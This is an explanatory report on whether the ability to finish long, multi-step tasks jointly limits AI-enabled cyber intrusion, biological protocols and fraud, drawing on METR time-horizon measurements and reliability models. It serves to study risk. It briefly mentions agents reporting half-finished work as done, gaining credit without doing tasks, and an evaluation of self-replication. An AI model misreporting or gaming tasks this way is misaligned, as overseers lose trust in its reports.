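# Long task completion as a shared limit on AI hazards

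## How task length could limit several kinds of harm at once

Long task completion is the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to finish work that has many steps that build on one another. People who study the dangers of AI usually sort them by subject, such as attacks on computer networks, biological weapons and fraud. But a network intrusion in many stages, a laboratory protocol that takes weeks and a deception that runs for months all require this same ability. If several of these hazards have been out of reach mainly because AI systems fail at long tasks, then improvement in one general ability could make them possible at around the same time, even if they have little else in common.

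An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that runs in a loop with tools and so can act over many steps without a person directing each one. The model reads the state of the work, chooses an action such as running a command or sending a message, reads the result, and chooses again. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, supplies the tools, memory and instructions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on such agents and describes a weakness common to them, the horizon gap, which is the distance between what a model can do in a single step and what the system built around it can reliably finish over many. A model that solves a research-level reasoning problem in one step may, on a job of several hours, lose track of an earlier decision or report a half-finished job as done. Part of the gap comes from the scaffold, since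 the same model completes longer tasks in a better one.

Similar ideas appear in earlier work. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and long-horizon planning, which means making plans of many interdependent steps, in any domain, and adapting them to obstacles or adversaries. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the abilities that call for safeguards, has categories for biology, cybersecurity and "Long-range Autonomy". The last covers any sequence of actions long enough to realise a severe threat without a human directing it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tracks "precursors", skills that lie upstream of hazardous capabilities. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) makes the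 strongest claim, treating success on long software-engineering tasks as a sign of the multi-step reasoning "on which most consequential autonomous actions ultimately rely". That is a sensible reason for choosing a test, but it is still an assumption.

Others expect the hazards to arrive one by one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers criminal use, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons in separate sections, though perhaps only for convenience. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that cyber operations happen entirely online and that training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding, so most other capabilities should emerge less dramatically and less evenly. Events in 2026 fit that account. AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first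 model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for attack exercises. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. These events also fit the shared-limit claim if cyber operations happen to need the shortest stretch of work. Telling the two accounts apart requires a clearer idea of what "long" means and of what is missing in each case.

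### Four senses of "long"

The most common measure of a task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the research organisation updates as it tests new agents, defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the agent succeeds at a stated rate. At the 50% time horizon, for example, it succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the agent works on them, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above sixteen hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes abilities that are also getting harder to measure.

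The time an expert needs for a task is only a rough guide to how hard the task is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed METR's figures from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that a jump from three minutes to thirty is much easier than one from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. AISI adds that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard.

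Another way to measure length is to count dependent steps. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it. The number of steps matters because a small chance of error in each one compounds over a long chain. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, separate the steps that a task requires from the steps that an agent takes, since repeated failures can turn a task that requires twenty operations into a run of eighty. They describe an agent in a simulated software company whose job was to ask a colleague where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account after the colleague, sent the question to somebody else, and waited. The task was short, but the run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes. For 81 turns the agent only reported that it was still waiting,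 and only two of its actions changed anything in the outside world.

Calendar time runs from the first step to the last, including all the waiting. Text processed is everything the agent has to read and write, counted in tokens, or pieces of words. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, runs exceed 20 million tokens although each decision is simple, as Wang and colleagues note. A task can involve a lot of text without being long in any other sense. METR gives the example of searching ten million words for a few facts, which many readers could split among themselves. Similarly, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

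Replacing a lost passport shows how much the four senses of task length can differ. Someone who knows the procedure needs perhaps an hour of attention. Most of the six or seven steps depend on the one before: report the loss, get a photograph, fill in the form, pay, attend an appointment, collect the document. The text comes to a few pages. The whole process takes several weeks, nearly all of it waiting. An agent that completes a full day's programming could still fail at this because its scaffold keeps no record from one week to the next, or because somebody has to turn up in person.

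Expert time is the best measured of the four, and dependent steps come closest to explaining why agents fail. Calendar time matters because the agent needs memory that lasts through gaps in the work. Chen and colleagues insist that such memory is separate from the amount of text a model can attend to at once. A scaffold can help a model with a small capacity for text complete a task of many steps by summarising along the way, though the summaries may omit an important detail.

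### Three harmful activities

In a multi-stage network intrusion, the attacker starts with a low-value foothold in an organisation's computers and works towards a protected system to steal data or halt operations. This takes an expert a long time and involves many steps, which depend on each other because what the attacker learns at one stage determines what is possible at the next. It need not take long in calendar time, since every stage happens on a computer and a fast agent might do days of skilled work in hours.

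An extended laboratory protocol is a series of procedures that, in the harmful case, produces a dangerous biological agent. It takes weeks or more, with much waiting between procedures, and involves a modest amount of text. Later steps depend on earlier ones, and an early mistake may go unnoticed until a late result fails, forcing the worker to start over. Someone also has to do the physical work.

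In a sustained fraud campaign, the fraudster builds a victim's trust over weeks or months before asking for money. Each message takes minutes to write, but the messages accumulate, and new ones must be consistent with what the victim was told months earlier. Deceiving a thousand victims in parallel multiplies the work but does not make the task longer, just as a thousand mathematics problems do not add up to one long task.

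*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) links fraud and intrusion through one function of AI models, advanced reasoning. The paper identifies this function through a review of model documentation, research papers and reports on consumer trends, which looked for features that criminals might use. It predicts that advanced reasoning would help them coordinate multi-stage attacks, stay consistent over extended engagements and adapt to a target's replies. This is a narrow version of the shared-limit claim, and at this stage of the work it is a forecast.

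### Length, knowledge and the other limits

An activity is length-limited if an AI can do each of its steps but fails to complete the whole. The agent that waited for its colleague is close to an example of this. Wang and colleagues say that no single step in the run was a familiar model error, and that the damage came from how the steps connected. An activity is knowledge-limited if the AI cannot do at least one of its steps because it lacks domain knowledge or skill. An agent cannot get past such a step by working longer, unless it can use the extra time to learn.

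Suppose that two purely length-limited activities need L₁ and L₂ hours of expert time, that L₂ is the larger, and that the time horizon doubles every D months. The longer activity then becomes feasible D × log₂(L₂/L₁) months after the shorter one. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon doubles every six to seven months over the long run, so an activity eight times as long would follow after three doublings, or 18 to 21 months. Over the nine months to January 2026 the horizon grew about sixfold, and at that pace the interval shrinks to ten or eleven months. Activities of very different lengths could thus become feasible within a couple of years of each other.

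The weak point in the arithmetic is that it uses a single time horizon for all kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the AI operates a computer by looking at the screen. If both horizons grew at the long-run pace, the shorter one would reach any given task length roughly three to four years after the longer one.

Many harmful activities fail because they lack something other than the ability to complete long tasks. A laboratory protocol needs trained people and materials that suppliers may refuse to sell. An intrusion needs access, and OpenAI's description of what Astra can do includes the condition "with the right tools and access". A fraud campaign needs accounts, some money, and someone who wants to commit fraud. Defenders can also intervene, as when a bank blocks a transfer or an administrator notices an odd login and closes the account. Each extra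 day gives them another chance, so a longer operation is riskier for a criminal as well as harder. Shevlane and colleagues observe that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail, so intent and money are evidently not enough.

They also point out that the user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that the model lacks, so a limit applies to the AI together with the people around it. A competent criminal who splits a long job into short pieces and checks each one removes the length limit, and the two together may be able to do the job well before the agent could do it alone.

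### A two-way test

Harmful activities can be sorted by whether an AI could carry them out if it could manage longer tasks with the same knowledge, if it gained the missing knowledge but could not manage longer tasks, or if both changed.

| Possible with more length alone? | Possible with more knowledge alone? | Possible with both? | What holds the activity back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Length |
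| No | Yes | Yes | Knowledge |
| No | No | Yes | Length and knowledge together |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Either; one can stand in for the other |
| No | No | No | Something else, such as materials or access |

Neither change is easy to make on its own. A new model usually has both more knowledge and a longer time horizon, so its success shows little about which one the earlier model lacked. To help a given model with length, experimenters can raise its token budget (the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt), improve its scaffold, or hand over the activity one piece at a time. To supply knowledge, they can add documents, hints, or an expert's answer at the difficult step. An agent that completes every piece separately but fails the whole activity is limited by task length.

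Testing an AI only on the separate steps of a long task can be misleading. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* estimates an AI's ability to copy itself onto other machines by combining its success rates on sub-tasks that could make up the full process. Low scores would show that the AI lacks necessary knowledge, but high scores would not fully settle whether it can complete the whole process, because it can also make errors between sub-tasks.

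Calling a task possible for an AI also requires specifying a success rate. METR notes that tasks where errors matter and are hard to check are worth handing to an AI only if it is at least 98% reliable. A fraudster with thousands of targets can tolerate failure in most cases, but a laboratory worker who loses weeks to every failed attempt can tolerate far less, and a failed intrusion may alert the defenders. An agent with a given time horizon at a 50% success rate could therefore be good enough for the fraud but useless for the laboratory protocol.

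An activity can be limited by both length and knowledge. Suppose an intrusion has thirty stages, all routine except one, which requires a software flaw that nobody has yet found. An agent that could find the flaw but loses track of the task by stage ten fails, and so does an agent that can keep working indefinitely but can't find the flaw. A model can meet OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. In biology, the High threshold concerns help that would let a novice create a known threat, which is largely a matter of knowledge. One route to the Critical threshold is a model that, with equipment attached, completes the full cycle without human intervention, which requires sustained work and the ability to do physical tasks as well as knowledge.

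Knowledge and the ability to complete long tasks can substitute for each other, which makes the test less clear-cut. METR takes its human times from people with little prior context, comparable to a new hire, and expects someone who already knows the project to do more in the same hours. An agent with the right background may likewise need far fewer steps. An agent that can keep going for longer can also search, experiment and learn from its mistakes until it has the knowledge it lacked. Learning this way is much faster on a computer, where another attempt may take seconds, than in a laboratory, where it may take weeks.

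## Theory of why long tasks fail

An agent that does every part of a long task well can still fail the whole of it most of the time, and simple arithmetic explains why. Picture the task as a chain of n steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. The step reliability, r, is the chance that the agent gets a step right when everything up to that point has gone right. If one wrong step ruins the result and nobody repairs it, the chance of finishing is the product of all the step reliabilities:

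P = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

When every step is equally reliable, this comes to rⁿ.

### A chain of 32 steps

Suppose a task has 32 steps and the agent gets each of them right 95% of the time. The agent would look competent on any single step, yet it finishes the task only 19% of the time. At 98% per step it finishes 52% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 72%. The same gains in per-step accuracy have different effects on shorter and longer tasks.

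| Step reliability | Finishes 8 steps | Finishes 32 steps | Finishes 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 3% | under 0.001% |
| 95% | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 98% | 85% | 52% | 8% |
| 99% | 92% | 72% | 28% |
| 99.5% | 96% | 85% | 53% |

A small test of single steps could easily miss the difference between 95% and 99% reliability, but over 32 steps that difference turns an occasional success into the usual result. Someone who counts only finished tasks sees almost no success while the agent improves from 80% to 90% per step, and then a new ability seems to appear suddenly. This suddenness comes partly from counting only finished tasks. The average number of steps completed before the first mistake rises more gradually, from 9 of the 32 at a step reliability of 90% to 15 at 95%, 23 at 98% and 27 at 99%.

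The error rate per step is more useful to track than the success rate, because halving it roughly doubles the length of the chain an agent can finish half the time. That length is about 34 steps for an agent with a 2% chance of error per step, and about 69 for one with a 1% chance.

The product also precisely distinguishes length-limited from knowledge-limited activities. In a length-limited activity, every factor is high but the product is low. For example, an agent that is 95% reliable on each of 32 steps finishes 19% of the time, and making one step perfect raises that only to 20%. In a knowledge-limited activity, some factor is near zero, and the product can't exceed that factor because no factor is greater than one. If 31 steps have a reliability of 98% and the remaining one has 2%, the agent finishes about 1% of the time. Perfecting the 31 good steps raises that to 2%, while bringing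 the bad step up to 98% raises it to 52%.

Many activities will fall between these cases. If an agent has a 95% chance of success on each of 31 steps and a 40% chance on one more, it finishes the task 8% of the time. Raising the weak step to 95% increases this to 19%, raising only the other steps to 99% increases it to 29%, and raising every step to 99% increases it to 72%. Each change raises the completion rate by more once the other has been made, so a model that improves in both ways at once can seem to get better suddenly.

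### The half-life of an agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured the chain in time instead of steps. Ord supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of expert time that a task requires. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate, and a constant one gives the same curve as radioactive decay:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task, S(t) is the chance of success, and h is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% time horizon. If an expert needs ten minutes for each step and the agent gets 98% of the steps right, its half-life is a little under six hours. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

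The time horizon at success rate p is then h × log₂(1/p), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.322h, and the 99% horizon is roughly h/70. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about 43 months after the 50% horizon does.

Ord judged by eye that this curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. It fitted the 80% horizons less well. A constant half-life predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, it was about a quarter (15 minutes compared with 59). METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons across models. Agents therefore failed short tasks more often than a constant half-life predicts.

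METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, and it differs most from Ord's half-life curve on very long tasks. Suppose the 80% horizon on METR's curve is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The curve then gives the agent a 1 in 11 chance of completing a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, while Ord's curve with the same 50% horizon gives it a 1 in 1,024 chance.

Hamilton (2026) tried a third curve, the Weibull, which adds to the half-life a shape parameter that is below one if the hazard falls as a task goes on and above one if it rises. The shape was below one for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best of them, and 0.37 for people. A shape between roughly 0.6 and 0.8 reproduces the four-to-sixfold gap that METR found. The Weibull fitted better for seven AI models and the logistic for another seven. Ord accepted the result and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline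 as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), withdrew the constant-hazard model and pointed out that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic does. Nobody can yet say which is right, because METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very diverse tasks at each length.

Ord may have conceded too much. The measured hazard can fall with task length even if agents do not become more reliable as they work, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that an agent has a constant hazard within each task, with a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and sixteen hours on the rest. It succeeds on 45% of four-hour tasks. A single constant rate would then predict 4% at sixteen hours, but the agent succeeds on 25%, nearly all of them the easier kind. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved a general version in *Within-task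 hazards of AI agents*, showing that curves like METR's, however precisely measured, are compatible with a hazard that rises within each task.

Zhao's remedy is to run the same task more than once. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task twice as long, and departures from that equality show whether the hazard rises or falls. In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose hazard clearly falls, and the hazard appeared to rise for all five leading models in the first data release. The evidence for a rise is weaker in the newer release and disappears when the analysis keeps only tasks that people completed under timed conditions. The test also assumes that a short task behaves like the opening stretch of a long one, so a rising hazard could mean that errors compound, or just that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer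 for people.

Direct scoring of steps suggests that agents become less accurate during a run. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last, though in older and weaker models. If step reliability falls during a run, long tasks are harder than rⁿ implies. The half-life still works as a rule of thumb near the 50% horizon, but it is not a dependable guide to rare successes or very high reliability.

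### The O-ring model

Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) uses the same multiplication to explain why small differences in skill go with enormous differences in income between countries. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned at a low temperature. In the model, a firm's output is proportional to the product of the qualities of its n workers, each of whom does one task. A quality of 0.95 can mean a 95% chance of doing the task perfectly and a 5% chance of making the finished good worthless.

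Kremer's model departs from ordinary economics mainly in assuming that quantity cannot replace quality within a chain, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. Raising one worker's quality also adds more when the colleagues are good, since the gain is multiplied by everyone else's quality. Firms therefore group workers of similar skill, and firms with better workers take on products that involve more tasks. Applied to harmful activities, this suggests that an expert's help with one difficult stage helps an agent a great deal if it can complete the other stages reliably, but little otherwise.

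Kremer's firms can, however, repeat the whole process as often as they like. Similarly, a thousand copies of a mediocre agent can attempt a chain of steps a thousand times, though no single attempt becomes more reliable.

Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* applies the idea to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks. The worker has a fixed amount of time and spends the time saved on the remaining tasks, which improves them. Automating one task changes the return from automating the next, and firms may have to automate several together or none. A criminal who delegates the routine stages of a scheme would likewise have more time for the difficult ones, so AI could help substantially before any agent could run the scheme alone.

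### Where the chain model breaks

In most real tasks, an agent can make some mistakes and still succeed. If it notices that a step has failed and can try it once more, a step reliability of 95% becomes 99.75%, and the chance of finishing 32 steps rises from 19% to 92%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits a task into its smallest steps and collects independent answers to each until one answer leads by a set number of votes. The system completed a puzzle of over a million steps without an error. By their formula, a lead of three votes raises a step reliability of 95% to 99.985%.

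Voting helps only where the agent is right more often than wrong. If the agent gets a step right 30% of the time and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the same formula gives the vote a 7% chance of picking the right answer. Repetition therefore overcomes failures caused by a task's length, but it can make failures caused by missing knowledge worse. The puzzle was also unusually convenient for voting, because the researchers knew the steps in advance and each step had one correct answer, which is true of few harmful activities.

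Retrying without a vote requires someone to notice the mistake, and agents are poor at that. Wang and colleagues traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents catch their own mistakes. The tracing may also contain errors, since a language model did it.

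An agent that notices its errors late has to do much more work. At a step reliability of 95%, an agent that catches each error immediately needs about 34 steps on average to finish a 32-step task. If errors show up only at the end and the agent has to start over, it needs about 165 steps, or five complete runs. Five runs might take an afternoon on a computer, but could take most of a year for a laboratory protocol that lasts weeks. Kremer's paper also considers work done in stages, where a mistake destroys whatever the earlier stages produced, so the best workers belong at the end. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if their work was acceptable.

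A task may also have many routes to success. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, Anand, Wang and Du (2026) built artificial tasks that always consist of eight operations but differ in which operations must precede others. The number of valid orders ranges from 40,320 with no such constraints to one when the operations form a single chain. A simple program that chose an order at random would always succeed in the unconstrained case and almost never in the chain. Even when the longest chain had only two operations, its chance of success was 1 in 16 or 1 in 70, depending on how the constraints were arranged. The programs were deliberately crude and were not language models, but the number of valid orders is the same for any agent, so the number of steps alone does not determine the odds of success.

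An activity with several possible routes is knowledge-limited only if every route contains an impossible step. An intruder who cannot get past one protected system may find a way around it, whereas a protocol with a single known method has no alternative route.

### An attacker who needs one success

An attacker who can tolerate failures may be content with one success in hundreds of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

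1 − (1 − p)^K

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 128-step task about once in 700 attempts, so in any ordinary test it would look completely incapable of the task. Over about 490 attempts, it would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

How much this extends an attacker's reach depends on how success rates fall on tasks far longer than the 50% horizon. With a hundred independent attempts and a constant half-life, the attacker has even odds of succeeding at least once on a task about seven times as long as the agent's 50% horizon. Under the logistic curve with the slope used above, the task could be about 140 times as long. Both figures extrapolate well past the data, and the gap between them mostly reflects how little anyone knows about rare successes on very long tasks.

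Repeated attempts at a task are also seldom independent. Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data that an AI's runs at the same task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An agent that has failed a task several times will probably fail it again. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives a formula for agents that carry notes from one attempt to the next, where the record of a failed attempt can make later ones less likely to succeed. If every attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 89% of the time. If the first attempt has a 20% chance but each later one has only a 5% chance, that falls to 50%.

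If an agent's occasional successes on long tasks come from a minority of tasks that happen to suit it, an attacker gains little by retrying a failed attempt against the same organisation, but trying a different organisation gives another chance of finding a task that suits the agent. Attackers who do not need to hit a particular target, such as a fraudster with thousands of possible victims, would therefore be in a stronger position than those who do.

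Defenders can also end a campaign early by detecting failed attempts. Suppose an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and each failure carries a 10% chance of exposing the attacker and ending the campaign. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's overall chance of success is about 9%. If the chance of exposure is 1% instead, the overall chance of success is about 50%. Detection can therefore matter as much as the agent's reliability.

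### Predictions that evidence can test

The order in which hazards limited by task length become feasible should depend on both how long each task is and how often it has to succeed. Under the half-life rule, an activity that takes an expert L hours and must succeed with probability p needs an agent whose 50% horizon is L / log₂(1/p). For example, an intrusion and a laboratory protocol might each take an expert 20 hours. If the intruder has many targets and accepts one success in a hundred, a horizon of three hours is enough. If the protocol must succeed four times in five, the agent needs a horizon of 62 hours. If horizons double every six to seven months, the protocol would become feasible 26 to 31 months after the intrusion.

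An activity should become achievable sooner if attempts are easy to repeat, feedback is quick and there are alternative routes. Intrusions against whichever organisation proves weakest have all three advantages. Mass fraud is easy to attempt repeatedly, but an agent may take weeks to learn that a deception has failed. Laboratory work should come last, even without counting the physical skill it requires, because attempts are hard to repeat and feedback is slow. If an agent could carry out a laboratory protocol while still failing at comparable intrusions, that would be strong evidence against the chain as an account of what limits these hazards.

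Another way to test whether length or knowledge limits an activity is to look at where runs fail. If length is the limit, failures should be scattered along the chain of steps, and the average number of steps completed should rise steadily from one model to the next, well before any model finishes. If knowledge is the limit, runs should tend to fail at the same step whichever model is working, and supplying the answer at that step should let them continue. Supplying the answer at an arbitrary step of a length-limited activity should change almost nothing.

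A plateau is a score that stays flat while agents keep improving at long tasks in general. In the earlier chain, one step succeeds only 2% of the time. If the success rate of each of the other 31 steps rises from 95% to 99% and then to 99.9%, the chance of finishing rises from 0.4% to 1.5% and then to 1.9%, but it can't exceed 2%. If all 32 steps improved this way, the chance of finishing would be 19%, then 72%, then 97%.

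A single model's performance can also plateau as its token budget grows. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a joint test in which a much larger budget gave one model a negligible improvement on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Such a plateau rules out a shortage of budget as the main obstacle, but it does not show that the model lacks knowledge, because an agent that never notices its mistakes also gains nothing from extra budget.

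Plateaus can end abruptly. If the other 31 steps have each reached 99.9% reliability by the time a new model learns the missing one, or a person supplies it, the chance of finishing jumps from about 2% to 97%. The longer general reliability improves during a plateau, the larger the jump at its end.

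## Measuring the length of software tasks that AI can finish

Predicting when AI will be able to complete a long activity requires measuring the time horizon of the best agents and its doubling time. The most widely used values come from METR's tests on software tasks. Software suits these tests because a program can check the results automatically, but this also makes it risky to apply the values to work that is harder to check this way.

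### From tasks to a time horizon

The current version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. METR took most of them from two existing benchmarks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and wrote some shorter ones itself. The easiest tasks involve looking up a fact, and mid-range tasks include writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* includes a longer task, speeding up a Python program by running it on a graphics processor, that takes a specialist about eight hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the answer right or wrong.

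METR then pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task typically gets about four attempts. METR ignores the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, successes at two hours and eight hours give a human time of four hours instead of five. If too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead of the measured time.

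To test a model, METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for it. The agent, meaning the model with its scaffold, then attempts each task in the main set six times, starting afresh each time and stopping if it reaches a time or token limit. This produces more than a thousand runs. Reviewers check whether the agent had enough tokens and whether it got credit on any task without doing the work.

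Each task now has a human time, t, and a record of successes and failures. METR fits a logistic curve to these, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. Nguyen and Fithian write it as:

log( p(t) / (1 − p(t)) ) = α − β log₂ t

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and the left side is the natural logarithm of the odds. A higher α means a more capable agent, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Many tasks belong to families of similar ones, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight to keep one kind of problem from dominating the fit. A family of nine tasks counts three times as much as a family of one.

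The formula gives a 50% time horizon of h₅₀ = 2^(α/β), because the odds are even and their logarithm is zero. At 80%, the odds are four to one and their natural logarithm is 1.386, so h₈₀ = h₅₀ × 2^(−1.386/β). To estimate the margin of error, METR randomly resamples its task families, tasks and runs many times, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that covers 95% of the resulting time horizons.

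Finally, METR takes the models that led the field when they came out, plots their horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates to fit the success curves. METR could therefore have found a pattern other than exponential growth.

### A worked reading

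In *tdko's Shortform*, for example, the forum user tdo (2025) recorded METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The first figure is about 5.5 times the second, or 2.45 doublings. The log-odds fall by 1.386 over those doublings, so β is about 0.57. The two time figures determine the whole curve, which gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of finishing a ten-minute task, 66% for a one-hour task and 26% for an eight-hour task.

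These percentages are averages over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon of about two hours is therefore a weak predictor of whether an agent will complete any particular two-hour task.

Horizons are also sensitive to small errors in the success rate, because the value of β makes the curve shallow. If GPT-5's true success rate at 2 hours 17 minutes were 45% instead of 50%, and the rest of the curve shifted with it, its 50% horizon would be about 1 hour 47 minutes, or 22% shorter.

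### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

METR's first paper, in March 2025, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown roughly a thousandfold in six years. It also suggested that the pace might have increased in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that this estimate depended on only six data points.

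In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The revised and removed tasks generally had confusing instructions, faulty marking or an easy way to cheat. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. The estimated growth rate over the whole period stayed the same, but the estimate for recent years rose.

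| Models included in the trend | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with the old estimates for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The recent trend steepened because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Some models' estimates changed a lot, but nearly all stayed within the earlier margins of error.

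| Model | 50% horizon in minutes, version 1.0 | 50% horizon in minutes, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin from 5.3 to 66 hours. In mid-January, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By early March Cotra, who works at METR, thought this forecast was far too cautious. Of the 19 software-engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had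 solved 14 at least once, and Cotra counted four that it solved reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than a naive reading of the agents' measured horizons would have suggested.

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information, a technology news outlet, for the main results. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That pace lies between the version 1.1 figures of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024.

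The new figures also fit the old ones. Growth from 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. Counting from February, that ends around the time OpenAI announced Astra in September. This is weak confirmation, because the margin of error for Opus 4.6 already included 40 hours.

### Work that needs judgement

In the November update, METR also gave models work that no program can mark. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

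Models are improving at this work too. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, and with Faisal's report that no model cleared the bar. Perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be something a researcher would want to use.

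The philosophy test matters most for the shared-limit claim because scoring an argument is presumably not a long task. A model that can do a week of programming but judges arguments less well than people do must lack something other than the ability to keep working, and learning to finish longer software tasks would not fix that. In the terms used earlier, judging arguments is closer to knowledge-limited than to length-limited, though the model lacks a skill rather than facts.

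A likely cause is the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. As Newsroom America explains, the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

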